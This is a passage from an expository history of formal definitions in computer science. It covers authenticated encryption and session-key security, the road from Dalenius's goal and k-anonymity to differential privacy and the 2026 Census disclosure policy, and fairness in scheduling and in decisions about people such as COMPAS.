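Goldwasser and Micali's definition was for public-key encryption, while most encrypted data relied on shared keys. In *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, Rogaway (2016) notes that fifteen years passed before he and three colleagues adapted the definition to shared keys in 1997. He attributes the delay more to a lack of interest than to any technical obstacle.

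Engineers had built systems without waiting for a formal definition. When Rogaway joined IBM from MIT, his colleagues were asking about Kerberos, a system developed at MIT for proving users' identities across a network. No MIT cryptographer had worked on it, and none of the papers he read defined what it was meant to achieve. One explained the design as a play in which a developer keeps improving the protocol until her critic can find no more attacks. Kerberos's designers had also assumed that encryption prevents tampering with a message as well as reading it. No definition of encryption at the time required protection against tampering, and Rogaway told one of the system's leading developers that Kerberos might be trivial to break even with semantically secure encryption. The developer apparently phoned Rogaway's former supervisor and questioned Rogaway's sanity.

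Authenticated encryption keeps messages private and lets the receiver detect forgeries. Cryptographers already had separate definitions of privacy for shared-key encryption and of authentication for authentication codes, the short tags that show who sent a message. Anyone who wanted both properties used both tools. Rogaway thinks this is the main reason nobody defined the combination until 2000. The tools can be combined in several ways, some of which fail, but nobody could say which ones without a definition of the combined goal.

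In the now-standard definition, an adversary interacts with one of two systems and must tell which it is. The first encrypts and decrypts properly with a secret key. The second returns random bits for every encryption request and rejects every decryption request. A scheme is secure if the adversary can't tell the two apart, except by trivial means such as submitting for decryption a ciphertext the system has just produced. The definition also covers data that the sender must protect from tampering but can't encrypt, such as the address on a packet. Designers adopted it quickly. An international competition for such schemes drew 57 entries, and TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects web traffic, allows only this kind of encryption.

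A later variant of the definition was flawed. In 2012 Ewan Fleischmann, Christian Forler and Stefan Lucks defined authenticated encryption for devices that must encrypt a long message as it arrives, and they wanted it to remain reasonably safe if a user repeated a number that should be used only once. Within two years, a dozen entries in the competition were claimed to meet the definition. In 2015 Rogaway and three colleagues pointed out that it permits an unexpected attack, because each block of ciphertext depends only on the message up to that point. If a program adds a secret to the end of whatever text it receives and encrypts the result, an attacker can choose the length of the text so that only the first character of the secret falls within a given block. The attacker then tries each possible character until that block matches, and continues with the next. Rogaway concedes that perhaps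 every scheme that encrypts messages as they arrive has this weakness, but he found other faults too. For example, the definition required encryption to work on the fly but in effect prevented decryption from doing so.

Rogaway's own definitions for distributing session keys, the temporary keys that protect a single conversation, also had faults. In his and Bellare's game, the adversary controls the whole network and can learn the keys of other conversations. At some point it takes a test, in which it picks one conversation, receives either the real key or a random one, and must tell which. Both ends of a conversation hold the same key, so the rules must forbid the adversary from asking the other end for it, which requires defining which two ends belong together. The 1993 version paired ends whose records of messages sent and received agreed. This worked, but it seemed to Rogaway to rest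 on an irrelevant detail. The 1995 version required only that some rule for pairing the ends exist, a choice he regretted almost immediately because nobody could see why it was right. Rackoff then found a different error. The 1995 rules made the test the adversary's last action, but a real attacker can continue after seeing a key in use, so some protocols that met the definition were unsafe. Bellare, Pointcheval and Rogaway repaired both faults in 2000 by giving each conversation an explicit identifier and letting the adversary continue after the test.

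### Koblitz and Menezes's critique

By the early 2000s, about half the papers at leading cryptography conferences followed the pattern of definition, scheme and proof. In 2006 the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes attacked this practice in "Another Look at 'Provable Security'". They argued that the mathematician's theorem-proof method often has little bearing on cryptography and often produces confusing and misleading papers. They discussed the encryption method that replaced the one Bleichenbacher had broken. Bellare and Rogaway had published it in 1994 with a proof that others took to cover chosen-ciphertext attacks. In 2001, after the method had become a standard, Victor Shoup showed that the proof did not cover adversaries who request decryptions after seeing the challenge. Other researchers soon found a proof for RSA that did.

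Koblitz and Menezes also doubted that an unnatural counterexample reveals much about real systems. If researchers can break a slightly altered scheme only with an artificial construction, that may even be reassuring, since it suggests they looked for a realistic attack and found none.

Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, called these claims "utterly wrong". He argued that adversaries look for situations the designer did not foresee, so the designer's intuition is least reliable in the cases that matter most. Some textbooks had defined a scheme as secure if an attacker could not find the key, or could not recover the whole message. Designers proved that their schemes met these definitions, then saw the schemes broken. People blamed the proofs, although the definitions were at fault. As for artificial examples, Goldreich noted that unrestricted chosen-ciphertext attacks had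 once seemed contrived too, before they harmed real systems.

Bleichenbacher's attack supports him on that last point. The flawed proof of 1994 supports Koblitz and Menezes insofar as it shows that a published proof is weaker evidence than it appears, but another cryptographer found the gap by applying the exact definition. Goldreich replies that cryptographers should respond to such mistakes with more careful analysis, not less analysis. He himself criticised a common kind of proof that treats a hash function as if it were completely random. He thought that this method had become a fetish and that cryptographers should abolish it. Rogaway, who had helped to popularise it, answers that the usual model is also unrealistic because it ignores the time and power that real computers use and the radiation they leak.

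### Dates and drafts

The starting date could be 1949, when Shannon asked what secrecy means for any cipher, or 1976, when public keys required a different answer.

| | Year | Years from 1949 | Years from 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First formal attempt: perfect secrecy | 1949 | 0 | – |
| First formal attempt: trapdoor functions | 1976 | – | 0 |
| Lasting definition: indistinguishability game | 1984 | 35 | 8 |
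| Same game with decryptions throughout | 1991 | 42 | 15 |
| Acceptance: Stinson's textbook | 1995 | 46 | 19 |

Rogaway dates the definition to the 1982 conference paper, which would shorten the wait for a lasting definition by two years. A strict reader might also object that "infeasible" had no exact meaning in 1976. The acceptance date applies to the basic game. Stinson's *Cryptography* (1995) presents random encryption and requires that encryptions of different messages look alike. The first explicit report of acceptance is in Dodis and Ruhl's *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited* (1999), which describes Goldwasser and Micali's two definitions as "still the mostly used ones today". For chosen-ciphertext security, the revised RSA standard of 1998 is comparable evidence.

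Two drafts were broken. The requirement that encryption be hard to invert was too weak, and so was semantic security as first published, until Sloan repaired it. A more generous count would add perfect secrecy, which is too strong for public-key encryption but remains the standard definition for adversaries with unlimited computing power. The basic game does not count as broken, because it never covered an adversary who sees decryptions, and cryptographers still use it where no such adversary exists.

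Session keys and encryption on the fly are separate concepts, and each had one broken draft definition. Authenticated encryption had none. On a strict reading, there was also no delay, because the researchers who noticed in 2000 that it needed a definition provided one that year.

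## Privacy in published statistics, from Dalenius to differential privacy

Anyone may read published statistics and try to use them to learn about a particular person, whereas an encrypted message is meant only for the reader who holds the key. In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not learn without it. This goal resembles semantic security, which Goldwasser and Micali proposed for encryption five years later, but statistics cannot achieve it.

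### Why no useful database can meet the goal

In *Differential Privacy* (2006), Dwork proved that every useful database violates Dalenius's goal. Her example concerns the American radio presenter Terry Gross. Suppose Gross's exact height is secret and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who has heard only that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman knows fairly little, but can use the database to work out her exact height. This is true whether or not Gross's own height is in the data.

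The general proof, which Dwork worked out with Moni Naor, turns the database's answers into a one-time pad:

1. A useful database gives answers that its readers could not have predicted. From these answers one can distil a string of nearly random bits, r.
2. Someone who knows the data picks a secret about an individual, encrypts it with r as the key, and gives the result to an attacker as a hint.
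3. Without the database, the hint looks like random bits and is worthless. With the database, the attacker can work out r and decrypt the secret.

Adding a little noise to the answers doesn't help, because error-correcting techniques let the attacker recover the same key from slightly wrong answers. Encryption doesn't have this problem because a ciphertext is meant to be useless to an eavesdropper, whereas a statistical office wants its readers to learn something.

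An attacker is unlikely to have a hint tailored to the attack. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, concede that their adversary is "arguably contrived" and warn against dismissing work on limiting disclosure as pointless. They conclude that any definition of privacy has to account for what the attacker already knows.

A more ordinary example suggests that Dalenius's goal was also the wrong one. In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2011) imagines a smoker, Mary, whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. The study harms Mary even if she took no part in it, and by Dalenius's standard it has violated her privacy, since her insurer now knows more about her health. But the purpose of such a study is to find out whether smoking causes cancer, and the result may also persuade Mary to quit.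 A usable definition has to separate the harm caused by a study's conclusions from the harm caused by a person's participation in it.

### Anonymous tables

Statisticians wrote a great deal about limiting disclosure, but Dwork found few rigorous definitions in their work and little about the adversary. Theoretical computer scientists had exact definitions by the late 1970s. In 1979 David Dobkin, Anita Jones and Richard Lipton studied databases that answer questions about groups, and they called such a database compromised if a user could work out an individual's value from the answers. This definition ignores partial leaks, as the early definitions of secure encryption did.

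Answering only questions about large groups does not protect individuals either. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of two questions to a medical database: how many people have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it. Both groups are large, but subtracting one answer from the other reveals whether Mr X has the trait. The database could refuse to answer the second question, but the refusal can itself reveal information, and if users can phrase questions freely enough, no algorithm can recognise every such pair.

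Interest then lapsed for about two decades, until Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in a dataset without names in the late 1990s. She did so by matching the dataset with the public list of voters on postcode, date of birth and sex, a combination few people share. Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati responded with k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of values in the identifying fields that occurs in it occurs at least k times. A publisher can replace ages with ranges and delete the last digits of postcodes until the table meets this condition.

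A hospital's table can be 5-anonymous even if the five men in it who are in their thirties and from one district all have HIV. A neighbour who knows that a certain 34-year-old from the district went to that hospital then learns his diagnosis without knowing which of the five rows is his.

In 2006, a fix called l-diversity added the requirement that each group contain at least l different values of the sensitive field. But a group can meet this requirement and still reveal a lot. If 1% of all patients in the table have HIV but half of the people in one group do, that group is 2-diverse, yet the neighbour's estimate of the chance that a man in it has HIV rises from 1% to 50%. The values in a group may also be closely related. A group with gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer is 3-diverse, but it still reveals that everyone in it has a stomach disease.

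A further repair, t-closeness, followed in 2007. It requires the mix of sensitive values in each group to be within a distance t of the mix in the whole table, and the distance can take account of how similar the values are. This prevents both attacks, but only for a single table. Suppose a man goes to two hospitals with the same illness. In the first hospital's table, half the patients in every group have heart disease and half have HIV. In the second, half have HIV and half have asthma. Each group matches its own table exactly, so both tables meet the strictest version of the definition, with t = 0. But anyone who knows the man went to both hospitals can tell he has HIV.

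According to *SoK*, a survey of privacy definitions by Desfontaines and Pejó (2019), these definitions share a deeper fault. They treat anonymity as a property of the published table, but nobody can rule out that a table leaks any given piece of information without knowing how the publisher produced it. For example, a publisher could sort the rows by age if Mr X is ill and by postcode if he is healthy. Both versions contain the same rows, so they are equally anonymous under all three definitions, but the order reveals Mr X's health to anyone who knows the rule.

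### Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction attack

Each attack on anonymous tables broke one kind of protection, so people could still try another fix. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim found an attack that works against every method that answers many questions fairly accurately.

Suppose that a database contains one secret bit for each of n people, such as whether they have a disease. Users may ask how many people in any chosen set have it, and the database answers with an error of at most E. An attacker with unlimited time asks about every possible set and then looks for a list of n bits that fits all the answers to within E. At least one such list exists, because the true one fits. Any other list that fits must be nearly right:

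1. Take the healthy people whom the list wrongly marks as ill. The true count for this set is 0, and the count according to the list is the size of the set. The database's answer is within E of both numbers, so the set has at most 2E members.
2. By the same argument, the list wrongly marks at most 2E ill people as healthy.

The list is therefore wrong about at most 4E people. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 100, the attacker gets at least 96% of the secrets right.

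Nobody can ask about every set of 10,000 people, but Dinur and Nissim also described a fast attack. If the errors are much smaller than the square root of n, an attacker can reconstruct almost the whole database by asking not many more than n random questions. Dwork and Roth use the name Fundamental Law of Information Recovery for the principle that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy.

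After Dinur and Nissim's result, a definition of privacy had to allow for deliberate errors and account for the privacy lost over a series of answers. Researchers still continued to work on anonymous tables, and both l-diversity and t-closeness appeared later.

### The definition of differential privacy

Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith published the new definition in 2006, at first under the name of indistinguishability. It gives up Dalenius's absolute promise for a relative one, that whatever happens to a person as a result of a release would have been almost as likely without that person's data. A process K satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ in at most one person's record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

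Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

- K is the process that takes in the data and produces what the office publishes. It makes random choices, and the probabilities refer only to these.
- D and D′ are the data with and without one person's record. Either can play either part, so the inequality works in both directions.
- S is any set of outputs that someone might care about, such as all those that would lead an insurer to refuse a customer.
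- ε (epsilon) is a number that limits the loss of privacy, and exp(ε) is e, about 2.718, raised to that power. If ε is 0, the output cannot depend on the data at all. If ε is 0.1, no outcome becomes more than about 10.5% more likely because of one person's record.

Mary's premiums may still rise under this definition, but they would almost certainly have risen without her record too.

Randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 as a way to ask embarrassing questions in surveys, satisfies the definition despite being forty years older. In a version with a fair coin, the respondent tosses it in private. If it lands tails, the respondent answers truthfully. If it lands heads, the respondent tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is "yes" therefore says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone whose true answer is "no" says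 "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3 for either response, so exp(ε) = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A listener who initially thought the two true answers equally likely can become at most 75% sure of the truth.

The survey can still be used to estimate the proportion p of respondents who would truthfully say "yes". The expected proportion who do say "yes" is 1/4 + p/2, so if 350 of 1,000 people say it, the best estimate of p is 2 × (0.35 − 0.25), or 20%.

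An office that already holds the true data can add noise to its results instead. The amount depends on how much one person can change the answer. One person changes a count by at most 1, and Dwork showed that noise with an average size of 1/ε is then enough. With ε = 0.1, the published count is typically off by about 10 regardless of population, which is negligible for a city of a million people but makes the count for a village of twenty nearly useless.

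### Why it lasted

Privacy losses under the definition add up. If one release satisfies it with ε₁ and another with ε₂, the two together satisfy it with ε₁ + ε₂. For example, if a respondent answers the survey question twice with fresh tosses, the probability of two "yes" answers is 9/16 if the true answer is "yes" and 1/16 if it is "no". The ratio is 9, and ln 9 is twice ln 3, the loss from a single answer. Two hospitals that published separate tables could therefore work out a limit on what the tables reveal jointly, which none of the earlier definitions allowed. Each new answer also uses up part of whatever total privacy loss the office has decided to allow.

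Later processing cannot weaken the guarantee either. If someone runs a program on the published output without going back to the data, the possible outputs that lead to any given result form a set S, and the inequality holds for every S.

The definition also makes no assumptions about the attacker's knowledge or computing power. Sweeney's attack depended on a voter list, and a publisher of anonymous tables has to guess which other lists exist. The inequality compares two probabilities that depend only on K and the data, so it holds whatever other lists the attacker has.

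Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the definition. Suppose that an illness runs in families and Mary's sister is in the data. Even if Mary's record is removed, an attacker can learn something about Mary from her sister's. Desfontaines and Pejó distinguish two readings. On a causal reading, the definition limits the effect of changing one record while leaving the others alone, and this holds without further assumptions. On an associative reading, it limits what an attacker can learn about a person, which holds only if people's records are independent or the attacker already knows every record but one. The causal reading fits the original purpose better, since it treats what the sister's record reveals in the same way as the finding about smoking.

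The definition also doesn't settle how large ε should be. Dwork calls this a social question, and it is hard because privacy losses accumulate over a lifetime and across many databases. An organisation can satisfy the definition with an ε so large that the guarantee gives almost no protection.

### Two hundred variants

By 2021, researchers had proposed approximately 225 definitions inspired by differential privacy, by Desfontaines and Pejó's count. The reasons vary. Sometimes the required noise is too large, and sometimes the original attacker seems unrealistic. Desfontaines and Pejó sort the changes into seven kinds:

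| Aspect | Original definition | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of loss | The limit holds for every output | Average the loss, or allow a small chance of exceeding the limit |
| What is protected | One person's record | Certain values only, or several people at once |
| Variation between people | The same limit for everyone | Different limits for different people |
| Attacker's knowledge | Every other record | Less knowledge, so that less noise is enough |
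| Form of the statement | A ratio of probabilities | Another description of what the attacker gains |
| Baseline for the gain | The data without one record | Another baseline, for people whose records are related |
| Computing power | Unlimited | Limited, as in most cryptography |

The best-known variant makes the first change by adding a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality.

All these variants treat privacy as a property of the process, not of the published table. Most also pass two checks that Daniel Kifer and a colleague proposed in 2010: later processing must not weaken the guarantee, and choosing at random between two private processes must itself be private. Desfontaines and Pejó think failing either check is a sign of a flaw, although other researchers have questioned whether the checks are necessary. Researchers have also invented some of the definitions several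 times under different names, and have used the same name for different definitions. The original definition remains in use, and most variants adapt it for a particular purpose rather than correct a flaw in it.

### Theorists and practitioners

Theorists adopted the definition quickly. In a 2009 conference paper, Ilya Mironov and three colleagues wrote that differential privacy had "recently emerged as a leading standard". Practice has been slower. In 2016 Damien Desfontaines, who co-wrote the survey, began dividing his time between Google's privacy team and a doctorate in Zurich. He recalled in an April 2024 talk, *Five stages of accepting provably robust anonymization*, that people at Google and elsewhere in industry mostly used notions like k-anonymity, while academic computer scientists seemed to have converged on differential privacy. He had expected industry to follow soon. By the time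 of the talk, he thought that the gap had, if anything, widened, and that a randomly chosen government agency that publishes statistics about people was unlikely to use differential privacy. He was then working for a company that sold differential privacy software, so he had little reason to understate its success.

He conceded that practitioners had some good reasons. The software was hard to use and did not support common kinds of analysis, and practitioners had little guidance on choosing ε. The famous attacks had mostly succeeded against data with hardly any protection, and few criminals were known to have tried them.

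The main exception was the US Census Bureau, which had used differential privacy since 2008 for OnTheMap, a service that shows where people live and work. It then tested a reconstruction attack on its own tables from the 2010 census, which it had protected partly by swapping records between places. The attack treats each published figure as an equation about unknown people, solves the equations, and matches the resulting records with a file that contains names. Desfontaines reports that the attack was far easier and more successful than people had expected, though critics asked how its success compared with a sensible baseline. He also reports that a state demographer told the Bureau's staff that users had always been able to rebuild individual records from the tables, though doing so was tedious.

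The Bureau therefore used differential privacy for the 2020 census. It added noise to the figures for small areas that states use to draw voting districts, but not to the state populations. Alabama sued to stop it and eventually dropped the case, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). States drew their districts from the noisy figures. America First Legal, a conservative group, sued in 2025 to force the release of new results. A court ruled that it was too late, and the group filed again.

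In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its final guidance, Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), to help organisations judge software vendors' claims. NIST described differential privacy as relatively mature and cited its use by the Census Bureau as a success, but said that a lack of standards could hamper adoption. Standards bodies rarely write such guidance for an idea that specialists still dispute, so its publication suggests that specialists had accepted differential privacy but that some organisations still needed help checking its guarantees.

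Fifteen months later the Census Bureau lost permission to use it. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order of 4 June, forbids adding noise to new statistical products from the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must instead make their figures coarser, by rounding or grouping, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had led to concerns about accuracy and trust. It also acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce detail for small areas and groups, where confidentiality risks are greatest. The Bureau plans to publish trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

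In *An American privacy emergency*, a protest that other leading researchers also signed, Dwork (2026) attributes the order to political interest and argues that coarser figures can be both useless and unsafe. She adapts an example about a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Publishing exact figures for a single company would be illegal, so the office publishes only totals for each town and each industry. The northern town's two companies employ 50 people in total, and the county's two breweries employ 45. The northern brewery is publicly owned, and anyone can look up that it employs 30. The northern bottling company must then employ 20 people and the southern brewery 15. In PAA's *Statement on Commerce’s Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), five organisations of data users and population researchers likewise expect less privacy, less usable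 data or both.

The brewery example shows that coarsening has the same weakness as the anonymous tables, because figures that are harmless separately can be revealing in combination. Critics are right, however, that noise reduces accuracy, especially in small places. The order also bans swapping, which the Bureau had used since 1990, so it rejects random changes in general rather than this definition of privacy in particular. A statistical office can accept that the definition is correct and still be unwilling, or forbidden, to add the noise it requires.

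### Dates and drafts

| | Year | Years from 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting date: Dalenius's goal | 1977 | 0 |
| First formal attempt: Dobkin, Jones and Lipton | 1979 | 2 |
| Lasting definition: differential privacy | 2006 | 29 |
| Acceptance by theorists | 2009 | 32 |
| Acceptance by practitioners | not by December 2026 | at least 49 |

About two decades of the 29 years passed without progress, and the lasting definition came only nine years after Sweeney's attack was published in 1997. The date given for acceptance among theorists may be slightly early, because "a leading standard" is weaker than "the standard" and Mironov had worked with Dwork on a related paper in 2006. The latest reasonable date is 2017, when the paper by Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith won the Gödel Prize, a major award in theoretical computer science. Acceptance among practitioners is still incomplete.

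Four drafts of the definition were broken, all because they were too weak: the 1979 definition, k-anonymity, l-diversity and t-closeness. Many practitioners still use k-anonymity, but it counts as broken here because specialists went on to repair or replace it. A stricter count of three would leave out t-closeness, which appeared a year after differential privacy and so could not have delayed it. The exact version of Dalenius's goal would be a fifth on a more generous count, but it was too strong, and Dwork stated it only to prove that no useful database could meet it.

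## Fairness, in scheduling programs and in decisions about people

Computer scientists use the word "fairness" for two unrelated concepts. A scheduler chooses which of several running programs acts next, and it is fair if it never leaves one of them waiting forever. A decision about a person, such as a loan or a prison sentence, is fair if it does not discriminate. Work on both concepts began in about 1966. Fairness in scheduling has had settled definitions since the 1980s, while researchers have defined fair decisions about people in dozens of ways and proved that the main definitions conflict.

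### Weak and strong fairness

In 1965 Edsger Dijkstra published a method for several programs to share a resource that only one may use at a time. A year later Donald Knuth pointed out that one of the programs might wait forever while the others took turns. Ruling this out for programs in general requires a definition of which runs of a system are unfair.

Suppose that two processes run side by side and share a number y, which starts at 1:

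- Process 1 sets y to 0 and stops.
- Process 2 keeps adding 1 to y for as long as y is above 0.

The program ends once Process 1 acts. But it doesn't specify when that happens, so in one possible run Process 2 takes every step and the program never ends. Such a run is unrealistic because, as Apt, Pnueli and Stavi (1984) explained, however much faster one processor is than another, the factor is always finite. A definition of fairness excludes the unrealistic runs, so a proof that the program ends has to cover only the others.

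Weak fairness requires that if a process is always able to act from some moment on, it acts infinitely often. The run above violates this because Process 1 is always able to act but never does.

Weak fairness does not guarantee that every process competing for a resource will get it. Suppose each process waits until a printer is free, takes it, uses it and releases it, but Process 2 takes it again and again while Process 1 waits. This run is weakly fair because Process 1 can act only when the printer is free, so it is never continuously able to act. A run is strongly fair if every process that is infinitely often able to act also acts infinitely often. This excludes the run, because the printer becomes free infinitely often but Process 1 never takes it.

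In *Impartiality, Justice and Fairness* (1981), Lehmann, Pnueli and Stavi reached these definitions from a simpler one. They called an infinite run impartial if every process acts infinitely often in it. If Process 1 takes a single step that changes nothing and then stops, no infinite run is impartial, because Process 1 can act only once. Every impartial run therefore ends, even though Process 2 will go on adding forever. Lehmann, Pnueli and Stavi therefore excused processes that are unable to act, which gives weak fairness, and then strengthened the condition to deal with shared resources. According to van Glabbeek and Höfner's *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018), other researchers independently introduced the same two notions at about that time.

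### Which notion of scheduling fairness to use

The definitions can apply to things other than whole processes, such as single instructions or particular communications between processes, and each choice gives a different notion. Apt, Francez and Katz (1988), in *Appraising fairness in languages for distributed programming*, knew of at least six for CSP, a language in which processes communicate in pairs. They complained that researchers chose among them by "subjective, implicit criteria", and proposed three explicit ones:

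- Feasibility: a scheduler can extend any unfinished run into a fair one.
- Equivalence robustness: changing the order of independent actions never makes a fair run unfair.
- Liveness enhancement: at least one program is certain to end under the definition that might otherwise run forever.

For example, a definition of fairness could require that choices available infinitely often be taken equally often. This definition is not feasible, because some programs have no run that satisfies it. One such program counts upwards from 1 and has two ways of adding 1, the second available only when the number is divisible by 3. Both are available infinitely often, but the program can use the second for at most a third of its steps. Of the six notions for CSP, only strong fairness between processes met all three criteria, and none did if more than two processes could take part in one communication.

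Dijkstra objected to the concept of fairness because nobody can refute a claim that a program is fair by watching it for a finite time. Schneider and Lamport replied in *Another Position Paper on Fairness* (1988) that the same argument would make it meaningless to require that a program end. Lamport later added that they had left out the real argument for fairness, which was its usefulness in reasoning about concurrent systems.

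In *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, Lamport (2000) argued that fairness in general means feasibility. But two feasible requirements can contradict each other. For example, with two endless processes, one requirement could be that only Process 1 acts from some point on, and another that Process 2 acts infinitely often. Both are feasible because a scheduler can extend any unfinished run to meet either one, but no run can meet both.

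In *Defining Fairness* (2005), Völzer, Varacca and Kindler proposed a narrower definition that avoids this. Völzer and Varacca discussed it at greater length in *Defining Fairness in Reactive and Concurrent Systems* (2012). One version uses a game in which two players take turns extending a run, each adding as many steps as they like. A requirement is a fairness requirement if the second player can make the finished run satisfy it, whatever the first player does. "Process 2 acts infinitely often" qualifies, because the second player can add a step of Process 2 at every turn. The definition excludes "only Process 1 acts from some point on", because the first player can also add a step of Process 2 at every turn. All the popular notions of fairness meet the definition, which has equivalent versions in topology and language theory. A scheduler can satisfy any countable list of such requirements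 at once.

By then researchers were asking when to assume fairness. Van Glabbeek and Höfner compared twelve notions of fairness, a weak and a strong version for each of six kinds of task, and ordered them by how many runs they exclude. They warn that ordinary schedulers tend not to be fair, so assuming fairness carelessly can lead to false conclusions about a real system. For many purposes they prefer a weaker assumption called justness, which roughly means that if some processes could act together, at least one of them eventually does something. Alur and Henzinger's *Finitary Fairness* presents a stronger variant of fairness that limits each wait to some unknown number of steps, which is enough to make asynchronous consensus possible. These newer assumptions have not replaced the older ones. *Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal μ-Calculus Formulae* (2024) gives formulas for checking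 programs under weak fairness, justness and a form of hyperfairness.

### Biased tests, 1966 to 1976

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger employers and by universities that received federal money. People soon asked whether hiring and admission tests broke the law, and psychologists tried to answer with mathematics. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) recounts this history for machine learning researchers, most of whom had not known it.

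Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias in 1966. Her definition uses the line that best predicts college grades from test scores for all students together. A test is biased for a group if this line consistently predicts grades that are too high or too low for the group's members. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias between black and white students. Larger studies later found that SAT scores predicted higher grades for black students than they went on to get.

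Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that fairness depends on how a college uses the scores. If 200 applicants from one group and 100 from another would succeed, he thought, the college should admit twice as many from the first group. His criterion requires the number admitted, divided by the number who would succeed, to be the same for each group. He recognised that this would always conflict with Cleary's approach of predicting each individual's performance.

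In the same year Richard Darlington showed how large the conflict was by restating both criteria, and two others, as correlations. A is a person's group, R is the test score and Y is later performance. Each criterion then sets how strongly the score may be correlated with the group. The last column gives that correlation when group and performance have a correlation of 0.2 and score and performance have a correlation of 0.5.

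| Criterion | Correlation of A and R must equal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | ρ(A,Y) / ρ(R,Y) | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | ρ(A,Y) | 0.2 |
| Group has no effect on the score once performance is known | ρ(A,Y) × ρ(R,Y) | 0.1 |
| Group and score are unrelated | 0 | 0 |

In the example, no test can satisfy any two of these criteria at once. Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or if group and performance are unrelated. Thorndike's value might have served as a compromise because it is the geometric mean of the values above and below it, but Darlington doubted that it would, since psychometricians were "not in the habit of agreeing on important definitions or theorems by compromise".

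Hutchinson and Mitchell list sixteen fairness criteria published in the decade after 1966, although some of their inventors only wanted to explore the possibilities. In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fairness, and the search for definitions largely stopped after that. In that issue, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick argued that group parity criteria could justify the discrimination they were meant to correct, and proposed maximising the expected benefit to society instead. Robert Linn wrote in the same year that every model contained values, which people needed to discuss openly. Nobody had a technical way to decide between values, and neither Congress nor the courts gave a clear answer.

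Test designers moved to the more tractable question of whether people of equal ability but from different groups are equally likely to answer a given item correctly. Nancy Cole, who had proposed a fairness criterion in 1973, later called the results of the effort "ultimately disappointing". But *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports that the testing profession still widely accepts freedom from "predictive bias", a requirement close to Cleary's, as a standard of fairness.

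### Treating similar people similarly

Computer scientists took up the problem around 2011, as companies began to use software to sort customers. One obvious rule, later called fairness through unawareness, is to leave race, sex and similar attributes out of the calculation. It fails because other data, such as a person's neighbourhood, can reveal the missing attribute. Another rule, statistical parity, requires that the same proportion of each group receive a favourable decision. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) showed that this permits clear unfairness. A lender could approve the best applicants from one group and deliberately choose weak ones from the other, perhaps to point to their defaults afterwards.

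Their own definition compares individuals. A classifier M assigns each person x a set of probabilities, M(x), for the possible decisions. It is fair if, for every two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d measures how different the two people are for the purpose in question, on a scale from 0 to 1, and D measures how different their probabilities are. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

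The definition generalises differential privacy. If x and y are databases instead of people, and d is ε times the number of records in which they differ, then with a suitable D the condition is exactly ε-differential privacy. But fairness lacks the obvious measure of distance that privacy has. Dwork and colleagues called their measure hypothetical and thought that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it. Fifteen years later, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the difficulty of finding suitable measures as the main obstacle to using the definition. It turns instead to maxmin fairness, which needs no measure and gives priority to the people who are worst off.

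Individual fairness also lacks the property that made differential privacy so useful. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) notes that combining two fair systems can give an unfair one. For example, an employer and a toy shop might each advertise fairly but bid for the same space on a web page. If the shop pays more to reach parents, parents see fewer job advertisements than equally qualified people without children.

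### The COMPAS dispute

American courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined one such product, COMPAS, using records from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased. Northpointe, its developer, replied that about the same proportion of black and white defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend, so the rating meant the same thing for both groups.

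Both statements were true because each side had applied a different definition of fairness. Neither definition was new. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), most criteria for comparing groups belong to one of three families. The table lists each family with the closest criteria that Hutchinson and Mitchell found in the older debate.

| Family | What must be equal in both groups | Nearest criteria before 1977 |
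|---|---|---|
| Independence | The proportion rated high-risk | Darlington's zero correlation |
| Separation | The proportion rated high-risk among those who reoffend, and among those who don't | Cole; Petersen and Novick |
| Sufficiency | The proportion who reoffend among those with the same rating | Cleary; Linn; Petersen and Novick |

ProPublica had tested for separation and Northpointe for sufficiency.

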